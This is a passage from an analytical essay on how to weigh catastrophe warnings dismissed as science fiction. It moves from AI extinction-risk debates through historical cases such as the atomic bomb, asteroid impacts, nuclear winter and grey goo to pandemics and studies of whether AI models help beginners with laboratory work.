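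Bareis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these predictions are "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers must prioritize. Their sample can't support that conclusion. They acknowledge that the databases leave out some of the critics and that much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and commentaries, which they did not review. They mostly report their findings as "many" or "few" papers, without counts.

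They also mistakenly list Marc Andreessen among the influential figures who help spread alarmist claims about AI. His best-known essay on the subject attacks people who make such claims.

### The industry and its experts

The science writer Philip Ball thinks the AI industry has chosen the story that everyone else now argues about. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), written after a young researcher's resignation from Anthropic caused public alarm, he argues that technology companies have exploited a long tradition of tales about thinking machines. He says they have also cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand, and presented technical progress as inevitable. Someone who accepts this story may ask how likely AI is to kill us but never ask why the companies should be free to build it, so Ball wants people to dispute the framing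 rather than the probabilities.

Bender (2026) traces the long-standing idea of thinking machines through works such as Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot". She says "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, because the scientists who coined it wanted a label that would appeal to the funder of their 1956 summer project.

Ball also denies that building a technology makes someone an expert on what it will do to society. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (September 2026), he complains that nobody seemed curious about how one Anthropic researcher had arrived at a risk of extinction above 10%. He distrusts experts' optimistic predictions too. Nobel laureate Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, and Ball suggests that people who actually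 develop drugs find this hard to take seriously.

This is a fair criticism of interviewers, but a prediction of AI catastrophe includes both technical and social claims. Engineers are well placed to judge what a system can do and whether they can control it. They have no special knowledge of how governments or armies would respond. The subheading of Ball's September article goes further, saying that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". By that rule, NASA would have been right to discount the Thiokol engineers' warnings about the Challenger's seals.

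Other critics focus on money. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, thinks apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the industry attract investment. Ball agrees that alarm can help sell the product, but he believes many who raise it are sincere.

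The commercial motive can't explain all the warnings. Bostrom was writing about the dangers of superintelligence in 2002, before companies were selling AI chatbots, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about such dangers. Some people also have a financial reason to play down the danger, including Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI.

### When the origin of a claim is evidence

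A claim can have a disreputable origin and still be true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing by a fire and imagining a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves. Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy.

The origin of a warning does matter when we have little except the speaker's word, and we can use Bayes' rule to work out how much. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a hazard is real. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the hazard was real, because the warning helps to sell its product, the Bayes factor is 1 and our estimate should stay at 10%. The company's commercial motive is no reason to lower the estimate further.

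Now suppose an employee has to give up a well-paid job to speak, and is four times as likely to do so if the hazard is real than if it isn't. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. If the employee then publishes test results that anyone can reproduce, the motive hardly matters, although we should still ask whether anyone left out tests that came out differently.

People who offer reassurance need the same scrutiny. Johnson (2009) considers how a court could judge a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider when judges can't check the physics and thousands of physicists are hoping for the experiment's results. He looks at the potential for faulty scientific work, credulity, neglect, bias, and influence. Examining these would help a judge decide how far to rely on a safety report, though it wouldn't establish whether the collider would make a black hole.

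### How fiction misleads in both directions

Many people have pictured the end of the world only through films and novels. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), suspects that this produces a "good-story bias", which makes us overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories, because they seem familiar. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. Such an extinction may be much more probable than an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes defeat, but it would be no fun to watch, so people may think it too far-fetched to take seriously.

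Someone who corrects for this bias should believe dramatic predictions less and boring ones more. Bostrom thinks the correction might also raise our estimate of the total risk. But it could just as well lower that estimate, depending on how much of it came from the dramatic predictions.

Yudkowsky opens *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) by complaining that more than half the time he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, he first hears about the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Writers invent and select events to entertain, so their stories are a badly biased sample of what could happen. They are a poor guide to AI for the same reason that detective novels are a poor guide to the murder rate in English villages.

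A critic who dismisses a prediction because it sounds like *The Terminator* makes the same mistake as someone who believes it for that reason. The screenwriters had no special knowledge of what machines will or won't do.

A feeling that something is absurd is a slightly better guide. The LessWrong Wiki's *Absurdity heuristic* says this feeling filters out a lot of nonsense. But it fails when a well-tested theory contradicts our intuitions, when a subject is too unfamiliar for us to have reliable ones, and when we consider the future, which tends to look absurd in advance. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives the example of a man who is sure that monkeys can't turn into humans and so refuses to think about evolution any further.

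### Why detail makes a story more convincing

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations, both in 1983.

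An invasion and a suspension of relations together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which relations are suspended. But the forecasters' typical estimate (the geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Tversky and Kahneman called this kind of error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, so the longer story seemed more likely.

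This experiment is good support for being suspicious of vivid scenarios, since one swayed even professionals. But it doesn't show which group was wrong. The forecasters who heard about Poland may have given too high a figure, or the others may have given too low a figure because they failed to think of any way for relations to break down. People may therefore overrate a detailed account of a catastrophe and underrate a vague warning that covers many possible accounts.

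### How the arithmetic of a long story works

The political commentator Richard Hanania uses arithmetic to argue that elaborate predictions usually fail. Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, points out that sceptics don't have to win every argument about AI catastrophe, because a single correct objection would be enough. If there are ten objections, and each has only a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is:

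1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 0.89

Hanania then lists eight objections of his own, with probabilities he admits he made up. They include a 35% chance that AI research will stagnate and a 30% chance that making AI safe will prove fairly easy. Together, the eight objections leave a 12% chance that the catastrophe will happen.

The formula assumes that the objections are independent, so that learning that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that the others are. If the ten objections are really five doubts, each stated in two ways, the 89% falls to 67%. If the ten are either all right or all wrong, it falls to 20%.

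Hanania concedes that some of his eight objections overlap. One may be part of another, and two others are similar. If we count each pair as one objection and keep the higher probability, the risk of catastrophe rises from 12% to 22%. He replies that he could also split his objections into more, but splitting an objection adds no evidence. If he divided the 30% chance that safety will be easy into three ways of making AI safe, their probabilities would still have to add up to 30%, unless he had found a reason to raise the total.

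Each objection, if right, must also be enough to prevent the catastrophe. One of Hanania's objections is that several very capable AIs might keep each other in check, but he accepts that this could also create dangers. If each of the ten objections had a 20% chance of being right, and only a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe if it were right, the 89% would fall to 65%.

A reader commenting on the essay reverses the calculation. If AI could kill everyone in many ways, each with some probability, only one of them has to succeed. Ten independent ways with a 20% chance each would give an 89% chance of disaster.

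Usually the routes to a disaster share some of their steps. Ten completely separate chains of five even-chance steps, each with about a 3% chance of running to the end, would give a 27% chance of disaster. If all ten depended on the same first two steps and differed only in the last three, it would be:

0.25 × (1 − 0.875^10) ≈ 0.18

Here 0.25 is the chance that both shared steps happen, and 0.875 is the chance that any given route then fails. Adding more routes could never raise the total above 25%. An objection to a shared step therefore matters much more than an objection to a single route. Ruling out a shared step would reduce the risk to zero, while ruling out one of the ten routes would reduce it only from 18% to 17%.

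Hanania reduces his 12% further by supposing a 40% chance that nobody could prevent the catastrophe and a 40% chance that politics would block any solution. That leaves about a 4% chance of a catastrophe that people could avert, which he considers high enough to justify working on the problem.

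## How often past charges of science fiction proved right

In 1897 H. G. Wells complained that if a novelist described the extinction of humanity, every reviewer in London would call the theme "utterly impossible". Wells considered it a "sober probability". Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, quote the complaint at the start of their history of research on existential risk.

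A hazard's resemblance to fiction counts against it only if people make the science-fiction charge more often about imaginary hazards than about real ones. Suppose critics had mocked as science fiction 60% of the warnings that proved false and 40% of those that proved true. The Bayes factor for a mocked warning would be 40/60, which would lower a hazard's probability of being real from 10% to about 7%. Nobody knows the true percentages, but for some well-known warnings we can compare what people holding each of the four views would have advised at the time with what happened later.

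### The atomic bomb before fission

Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* describes a war in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities and go on exploding for years. Scientists already knew that radioactive elements release a great deal of energy, but nobody knew how to make them release it quickly.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". The experiments he knew of used far more energy than they released. He added that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercial scale.

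The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a possible method. Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the first reaction would lead to two more, then four, then eight. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but he didn't know of any element that would do this.

The Nuclear Secrecy Blog examines the patent and finds it muddled. Its main examples depend on particles that nobody had observed, such as two neutrons stuck together, and one reaction in beryllium would absorb energy instead of releasing it. The blog concludes that people at the time could reasonably have dismissed Szilard. A commenter objects that the idea of paired neutrons was not cranky, since Rutherford had suggested it in 1920. The objection is fair, but the patent still lacked the one element its scheme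 depended on.

Anyone who required a precedent or a known mechanism would have dismissed the atomic bomb in 1934. Someone who accepted weaker evidence when the stakes were higher could have justified a small experiment. Szilard wanted about £2,000 to test all 92 known elements, but he couldn't raise it. If early notice of atomic weapons had been worth £20 million to the British government, a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right element would have justified the expense. The money might still have achieved nothing, since Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons that same year and split its nuclei without noticing.

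The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938. Within months, physicists confirmed that splitting uranium releases spare neutrons, the missing part of the mechanism, and an American bomb destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. Rutherford's scepticism was defensible for about five years. After that, anyone who had dismissed the bomb as fiction needed to notice that the evidence had changed. Szilard noticed at once because he had already worked out what would follow from such a discovery.

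Szilard had read Wells's novel in 1932 but did not count it among his inspirations, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. He later said that it had taught him what a chain reaction would mean, and that he kept his patent secret for this reason. The novel helped him think about the consequences of a bomb, though it was no evidence that one would work.

### Asteroid impact

Lord Byron reportedly wondered whether people would one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. The danger of an impact got little serious attention until 1980, when Luis Alvarez, Walter Alvarez, Frank Asaro and Helen Michel argued that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. They had found about 30 times the usual amount of iridium in a thin layer of Italian clay from the time of the extinction, and about 160 times the usual amount at a Danish site. Iridium is rare in the earth's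 crust but more common in asteroids. They calculated that the asteroid was roughly 10 kilometres across.

In 1985 a *New York Times* editorial said astronomers should leave it to astrologers to look to the stars for the causes of earthly events. Six years later, researchers identified a buried crater about 180 kilometres wide at Chicxulub in Mexico, and its age proved to match that of the extinction of the dinosaurs.

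In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crash into Jupiter and leave dark marks, some about as wide as the Earth. After that, the idea of an impact on Earth was harder to laugh at. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that goal a couple of years late. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half. NASA also tested a defence in September 2022, when it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit by 33 minutes, well above the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

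Asteroid impacts had a precedent, though a very old one, and a mechanism physicists could calculate. Anyone applying the first three views would therefore have taken the hazard seriously by the early 1980s. Judging the warning by who gave it would have produced a more mixed answer, since some of the keenest supporters of asteroid defence after the Cold War were nuclear weapons designers. Their profession was a reason to question the bombs they wanted to build, but it did not weaken the evidence from the crater.

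The asteroid 2024 YR4 later provided a test of how people deal with a specific warning. Astronomers first detected it on 27 December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a local area. SpaceDaily reports that an international warning network issued a formal notice on 29 January 2025, after the chance of an impact in 2032 had passed 1%. CBS News reported that the estimate peaked in February at 3.1% (about 1 in 32) by NASA's calculations and 2.8% by the European Space Agency's. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) says this 3.1% was the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The previous record was 2.7%, for the asteroid Apophis in 2004. Within days of the peak, NASA had cut the figure to 0.004%.

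Such estimates normally keep growing and then vanish, though the pattern may seem suspicious. Suppose the first observations fit 1,000 equally likely orbits, ten of which hit the earth. The risk is 1%. If new observations rule out 680 of the orbits that miss, ten of the remaining 320 still hit, and the risk rises to 3.1%. Once astronomers rule out those ten, it falls to zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* gives the same explanation for the rise.

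If the estimates are accurate, about 31 of every 32 warnings that give a 3.1% chance of impact should be followed by no impact. Such a warning is therefore not shown to be a mistake when no impact follows, and a critic who counted each of these cases as a false alarm would conclude that astronomers are nearly always wrong.

### Nibiru, the Jupiter Effect and the missing famines

Believers expected a planet called Nibiru to hit the earth on 21 December 2012. The story came from Nancy Lieder, who said that aliens had warned her through an implant in her brain, and who originally gave the date as 2003. The claim was extraordinary because well-tested astronomy contradicted it. Three years before the collision, a planet falling in from deep space would already have been closer than Uranus, which amateurs can see through binoculars. The prediction would have failed under all four views. Only someone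 who accepted weaker evidence as the stakes rose, with no minimum, might have felt obliged to prepare.

*The Jupiter Effect*, a 1974 book by the astrophysicists John Gribbin and Stephen Plagemann, predicted that the planets would gather on one side of the sun in 1982 and set off a major earthquake in California. According to the book, the planets' gravity would raise tides on the sun, which would cause solar storms. Particles from the storms would disturb the earth's atmosphere and slightly change the speed of the earth's rotation, which would jolt the already strained San Andreas Fault.

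A mechanism has to be strong enough to produce the predicted effect, and the tide that Jupiter raises on the sun is less than a millimetre high. Someone who asked only whether qualified people had proposed a mechanism might have accepted the prediction anyway. Gribbin withdrew it before the date arrived, and the planets gathered, rather loosely, without the predicted earthquake.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* is a harder case. Published in 1968, it opened with the words "The battle to feed all of humanity is over," and forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, notably in Bangladesh and Cambodia, but far fewer than the book predicted, and the world's population has since more than doubled.

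Hardly anyone could have called mass famine science fiction in 1968. China had lost tens of millions of people to famine a few years earlier, and India had depended on American grain after its monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966. The mechanism was also simple, since a population that grows faster than its harvests eventually runs out of food. By the standards of the first three views, the hazard was plausible and deserved precautions.

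Ehrlich mistakenly treated a plausible famine as a certain one. Plant breeders had already developed wheat that produced much more grain, and Indian scientists had begun testing it in 1963. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The fourth view works best here, because someone applying it would have asked why a butterfly specialist was so sure about the future of farming. The overconfidence also did harm, because fear of overpopulation helped justify coercive policies, including a mid-1970s campaign in which Indian officials sterilized millions of people, many of them under pressure.

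The book came too late to have contributed to the new wheat, although its defenders sometimes say that its warning helped prevent the famine. But earlier fears of hunger helped fund the research, so the wider alarm may have prevented some of the predicted harm.

### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of molecules that could copy themselves. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. They would outweigh the earth in less than two days if they hadn't run out of raw materials long before. Drexler worried that tough machines able to feed on almost anything could spread like pollen and destroy all life, a disaster that became known as grey goo.

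The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that no machine could build things atom by atom, because its fingers would be too fat to work in such a small space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. In a published exchange in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes in living cells already assemble molecules precisely. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and accused Drexler of frightening children.

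Smalley had identified real gaps in the mechanism, but he had not shown that grey goo was impossible. Bacteria copy themselves and feed on what they find around them, so the general idea didn't contradict known science. But nobody had a design for an artificial version that could outcompete bacteria.

In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported finding no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines of this kind in the foreseeable future. They thought regulators should pay more attention to the possible toxicity of nanoparticles, which factories were already making. That year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix revised the original warning. They argued that manufacturers would have no reason to build machines that forage in the open, because a small fixed factory would be simpler and more efficient. This makes an accident much less likely, but someone might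 still build the dangerous version on purpose, which Phoenix and Drexler considered a risk.

### Nuclear winter

Researchers had mentioned the smoke from a nuclear war in the 1960s, but according to Physics Today, nobody estimated how much sunlight it would block until 1982. *Nuclear winter* (Turco et al., 1983), which Carl Sagan co-wrote, adapted methods for studying volcanic eruptions. In its main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war would start fires whose smoke would lower temperatures on land to about −20°C within a month.

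*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) traces the response to the original nuclear winter paper. Critics objected that its model was one-dimensional, left out important feedbacks and dealt poorly with rain, which washes smoke out of the air. More than 25 researchers worked on improved models over the following years. Many found less drastic cooling than the original paper, but most still found significant effects around the world. Government interest faded when the Cold War ended, although nobody had disproved the basic idea.

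The argument resumed in 2007, when researchers began modelling a smaller war between India and Pakistan. One group calculated that it would cool the world by about 1.1°C in the first year and 1.6°C at the peak. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the same war with the same climate model and found no nuclear winter. The two groups disagreed mainly about how much fuel the cities contained and whether it would feed a firestorm strong enough to carry soot into the stratosphere, where rain cannot remove it. A study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then found more cooling than the Los Alamos study, but the cooling ended sooner than the first group had calculated.

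Large fires have provided mixed evidence for nuclear winter. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells could damage harvests in southern Asia, but the smoke stayed too low in the atmosphere to do so. In 2017, however, sunlight warmed the smoke from Canadian forest fires and lifted it far into the stratosphere, as the theory requires.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is the most thorough recent review. Its committee describes four possible wars, from a single detonation to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, but did no modelling of its own and does not estimate how much any of them would cool the earth. The committee concludes that scientists understand the climate's response fairly well but know much less about how wars would unfold, how modern cities would burn and how societies would cope. It recommends that different groups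 run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results.

Political motives have been part of this dispute from the start. The physicist Edward Teller, a strong supporter of nuclear weapons, called Sagan a "propagandizer", and Sagan did use the theory to argue for large cuts in arsenals. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the director of the NASA centre where three of Sagan's co-authors worked feared angering the Reagan administration. Publicity mattered too. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), one person involved thought the story benefited from reporters who had returned from the American invasion of Grenada with little else to write about.

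*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe effects, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally doubt them. This is a good reason to examine the assumptions on both sides. But two of those weapons laboratories, Livermore and Los Alamos, reached different results, so knowing who pays a scientist is not enough to predict their conclusion. Better measurements of the fuel in burning cities would do more to settle the question.

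In 1983, a mechanism and the record of volcanic eruptions were enough to justify taking nuclear winter seriously, and the enormous stakes justified paying for more research. The evidence did not justify confidence in a forecast of −20°C, and it still doesn't. The hazard remains plausible, however, and a United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

### Why the list gives no accuracy rate

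Any count of how often the sceptics were right in these cases would depend on who chose the cases. Open Philanthropy describes the same problem in debates about long-range forecasting, where writers who think it is feasible list a few old forecasts that came true, and writers who think it isn't list a few that failed badly.

Selective memory makes the problem worse. Suppose critics mocked 1,000 warnings over the past century and only ten of them were right. If people remember all ten, but only ten of the 990 that were wrong, mockery will seem to have been mistaken half the time, when it was mistaken only 1% of the time.

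Successful precautions distort the record, because a harm that people prevented looks like a false alarm. Programmers spent years repairing computers that stored only the last two digits of the year, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. Some countries that had done much less also had few problems, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the repairs prevented a disaster or wasted money.

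The closest thing to a systematic count is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, although it covers health and environmental regulation rather than catastrophes. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which someone claimed that a government had regulated a minor or non-existent risk. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

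Only four cases met this standard:

- the American campaign to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- American restrictions on irradiated food
- extra planting of maize in 1971, in case a crop disease returned

They judged the risk real in 28 of the other cases, including damage to the ozone layer, and considered the science unsettled in 32.

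Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their numbers can't support such a general claim. They count four false alarms among 88 cases, or about 5%. That figure treats every unsettled case as not a false alarm and leaves out 11 alarms on which regulators never acted, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. If we count only the 28 real risks, the four false alarms and those 11, and assume that all 11 were false, the share of false alarms rises to 15 out of 43, or 35%. This probably overstates the share, but it shows how much the result depends on the definition of a false alarm. The sample also can't show how often warnings in general are false, because it includes only cases that critics had already called false alarms.

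A proper test would begin with every warning of catastrophe in a preselected set of newspapers, journals and official records. One group of researchers, without knowing the outcomes, would record what each warning predicted and by when, how strong the evidence was, and whether critics called it fiction. A second group would sort the outcomes into harms that occurred, harms that people prevented, harms that were never likely, and cases that are still open. Both steps would be needed to calculate whether critics called false warnings fiction more often than true ones.

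Nobody appears to have measured how often people were right to dismiss a risk as science fiction. Researchers have scored old predictions on narrower subjects. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) uses forecasts from an earlier study by Philip Tetlock to test whether people can predict changes to national borders and to the list of countries with nuclear weapons. These changes are rare, but they happen often enough for researchers to score the forecasts. Nobody could score warnings of human extinction this way, because no one would survive to record one that came true.

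## Pandemics and engineered organisms as test cases

We can rank biological hazards by how much of what we know about them comes from observation rather than inference. Natural pandemics, which have killed millions of people, come first, followed by laboratory escapes, deliberate attacks, and an engineered pathogen worse than any natural one. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, come last. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in known life.

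### Natural pandemics

Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic have risen over time. According to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*, researchers in the 1920s estimated about 21.5 million. A 1991 recalculation gave 24.7 to 39.3 million, and a 2002 estimate gave about 50 million, with an upper limit of 100 million. Fifty million was nearly 3% of the world's population at the time, and most of the victims died within a four-month period.

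Countries reported 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19 between 2020 and 2023, but WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that 22.1 million more people died in those years than earlier trends would have predicted. The larger figure includes unreported COVID-19 deaths and deaths from other causes, such as disrupted health care. It is about 0.3% of the world's population, and the 1918 pandemic killed roughly ten times that share.

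Two fast-moving pandemics have each killed more than 20 million people since 1900. That suggests about a 1.6% chance of such a pandemic each year, or 15% in any ten years. Two cases are too few for a precise rate, but the risk is clearly large enough to prepare for.

Human extinction is much further from anything in the historical record. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, found one mammal that disease has wiped out, a species of rat on Christmas Island. They also note that the Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98% of their population after European diseases arrived. The Abenaki had no immunity and were struck by several diseases at once, which is unlikely to happen to the whole world naturally.

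The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of a natural pandemic causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 10,000. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, objects that nobody would expect even one such catastrophe if COVID-19 happened 10,000 times. A reader replied that the comparison should be with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far more lethal. The reader is right, but nobody knows how many of those would be lethal enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Our species' long survival is better evidence that the risk is low.

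### Two different failures before COVID-19

Governments had known for years before COVID-19 that a pandemic was likely, although nobody could have predicted the particular virus. Britain's 2017 National Risk Register warned that pandemic influenza could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in the country. In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen, to its list of research priorities.

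British officials had also simulated a severe influenza pandemic, in an October 2016 exercise called Cygnus, and its report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with one. In 2019 American officials ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which a flu killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report that October described equipment shortages and confusion over which agency was in charge. Both governments had foreseen a pandemic but failed to fix problems that their exercises had exposed.

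Britain also misjudged what to expect. The same 2017 register listed new infectious diseases separately from influenza, and suggested that an outbreak of one might kill up to 100 people. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 in Britain. Officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2016, but most of their planning was for influenza.

The estimate of 100 deaths was reasonable for a disease like SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. People with SARS were most infectious after they became seriously ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them. COVID-19 often spread before people had symptoms. Planners who relied on SARS as a precedent would have missed this difference. Thinking about mechanisms could have led them to ask what would happen if a coronavirus spread earlier in an infection.

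More imagination might have corrected the register, but fixing the problems Cygnus exposed required money and someone responsible for spending it. After MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, South Korea had a stronger reason to act. It changed its rules to let laboratories use new tests quickly in an emergency, and it was testing widely within weeks of its first COVID-19 cases.

### Laboratory escapes

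Pathogens have escaped from laboratories many times. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a university laboratory. After the SARS outbreak ended in 2003, researchers caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, and the Beijing infections spread to other people and killed one of them.

An escaped virus may also have caused a pandemic. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, and a virus evolving naturally would have changed much more in that time. Many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Whether COVID-19 came from an animal market or a laboratory is still disputed, so we can't use it to settle how dangerous laboratories are.

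The remaining step is to reason from these escapes to a severe pandemic caused by a pathogen that scientists have made more dangerous. A report that the US government commissioned from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident with such research in the United States at between 0.002% and 0.1%. The top figure is 50 times the bottom one, but both rest partly on records of how often people and equipment fail. Estimates for a large asteroid impact similarly rest on small impacts and known physics.

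### Deliberate release

Outside war, attackers have so far killed few people with biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a count of 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which together caused one death. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 caused deaths, killing five people.

States have done more harm. Historians record 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons between 1915 and 2000, and one Japanese attack in China caused an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Eighteen cases in 85 years suggests about a 20% chance of a case each year, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie halve this figure because many of the cases occurred in wars between great powers, which are rare.

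This record could mean that few people want to cause a plague or that few are able to. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasizes the second explanation in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She points out that since the 1980s people have said each new technology would make biological weapons easy to build, overlooking tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by working together and cannot fully write down.

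Her best example is a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that received samples of an anthrax weapon and detailed instructions for producing it. The staff still could not make it until scientists from the original institute came to work alongside them, and achieving production took five years. She adds that turning a dangerous germ into a weapon takes further stages, each of which needs different skills and can ruin the earlier work.

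This is strong evidence against assuming that anyone with instructions can carry them out, but weaker evidence about the future, because better tools may reduce the skill required. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Both sides make claims about what unskilled people can do with help, and researchers can test those claims with harmless laboratory work.

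### Testing whether AI helps beginners

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

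Anyone who took these answers literally would have raised their estimate to 1.5% immediately. But a written test measures a model's knowledge, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that knowledge isn't enough.

The nonprofit Active Site then ran a randomized trial with 153 beginners, who spent up to eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that 6.6% of the internet-only group completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group with AI. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 12% without AI and 27% with it.

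After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of this size was sensible. The trial showed that AI had not turned many beginners into competent laboratory workers by mid-2025, but there were only about five successes in one group and four in the other, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is also weak evidence about newer models or people who already have training.

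The forecasters said in advance what evidence would change their minds, which Andreessen complains that people who warn about AI never do. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7%, for example, if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed.

Their numbers remain very uncertain. In the first round, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, so two fairly typical forecasters could differ by a factor of 200. Narayanan and Kapoor would say no government should treat the median as a measurement. The median may still help officials compare precautions. In the 2025 study, the median expert thought the risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also had strong safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

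### A pathogen worse than any natural one

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far less severe than one that threatens civilization. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, no known disease combines the worst levels of lethality, spread and resistance to treatment, but various diseases have reached an extreme in one of these. Untreated rabies is almost always fatal, for example, and the 1918 influenza reached nearly every community in the world.

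Even if some pathogens are very deadly and others spread easily, a single pathogen may not be able to do both. Similarly, some vehicles can fly and others can carry 400,000 tonnes, but no vehicle can do both. There are often evolutionary trade-offs between a pathogen's deadliness and its ability to spread. People who engineered a pathogen might be able to avoid some of these trade-offs, but the claim that they could avoid enough of them to combine both traits is still an inference.

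In 2011 two teams announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another, and some virologists had thought it might be unable to spread easily between people. The experiments made that view much harder to defend.

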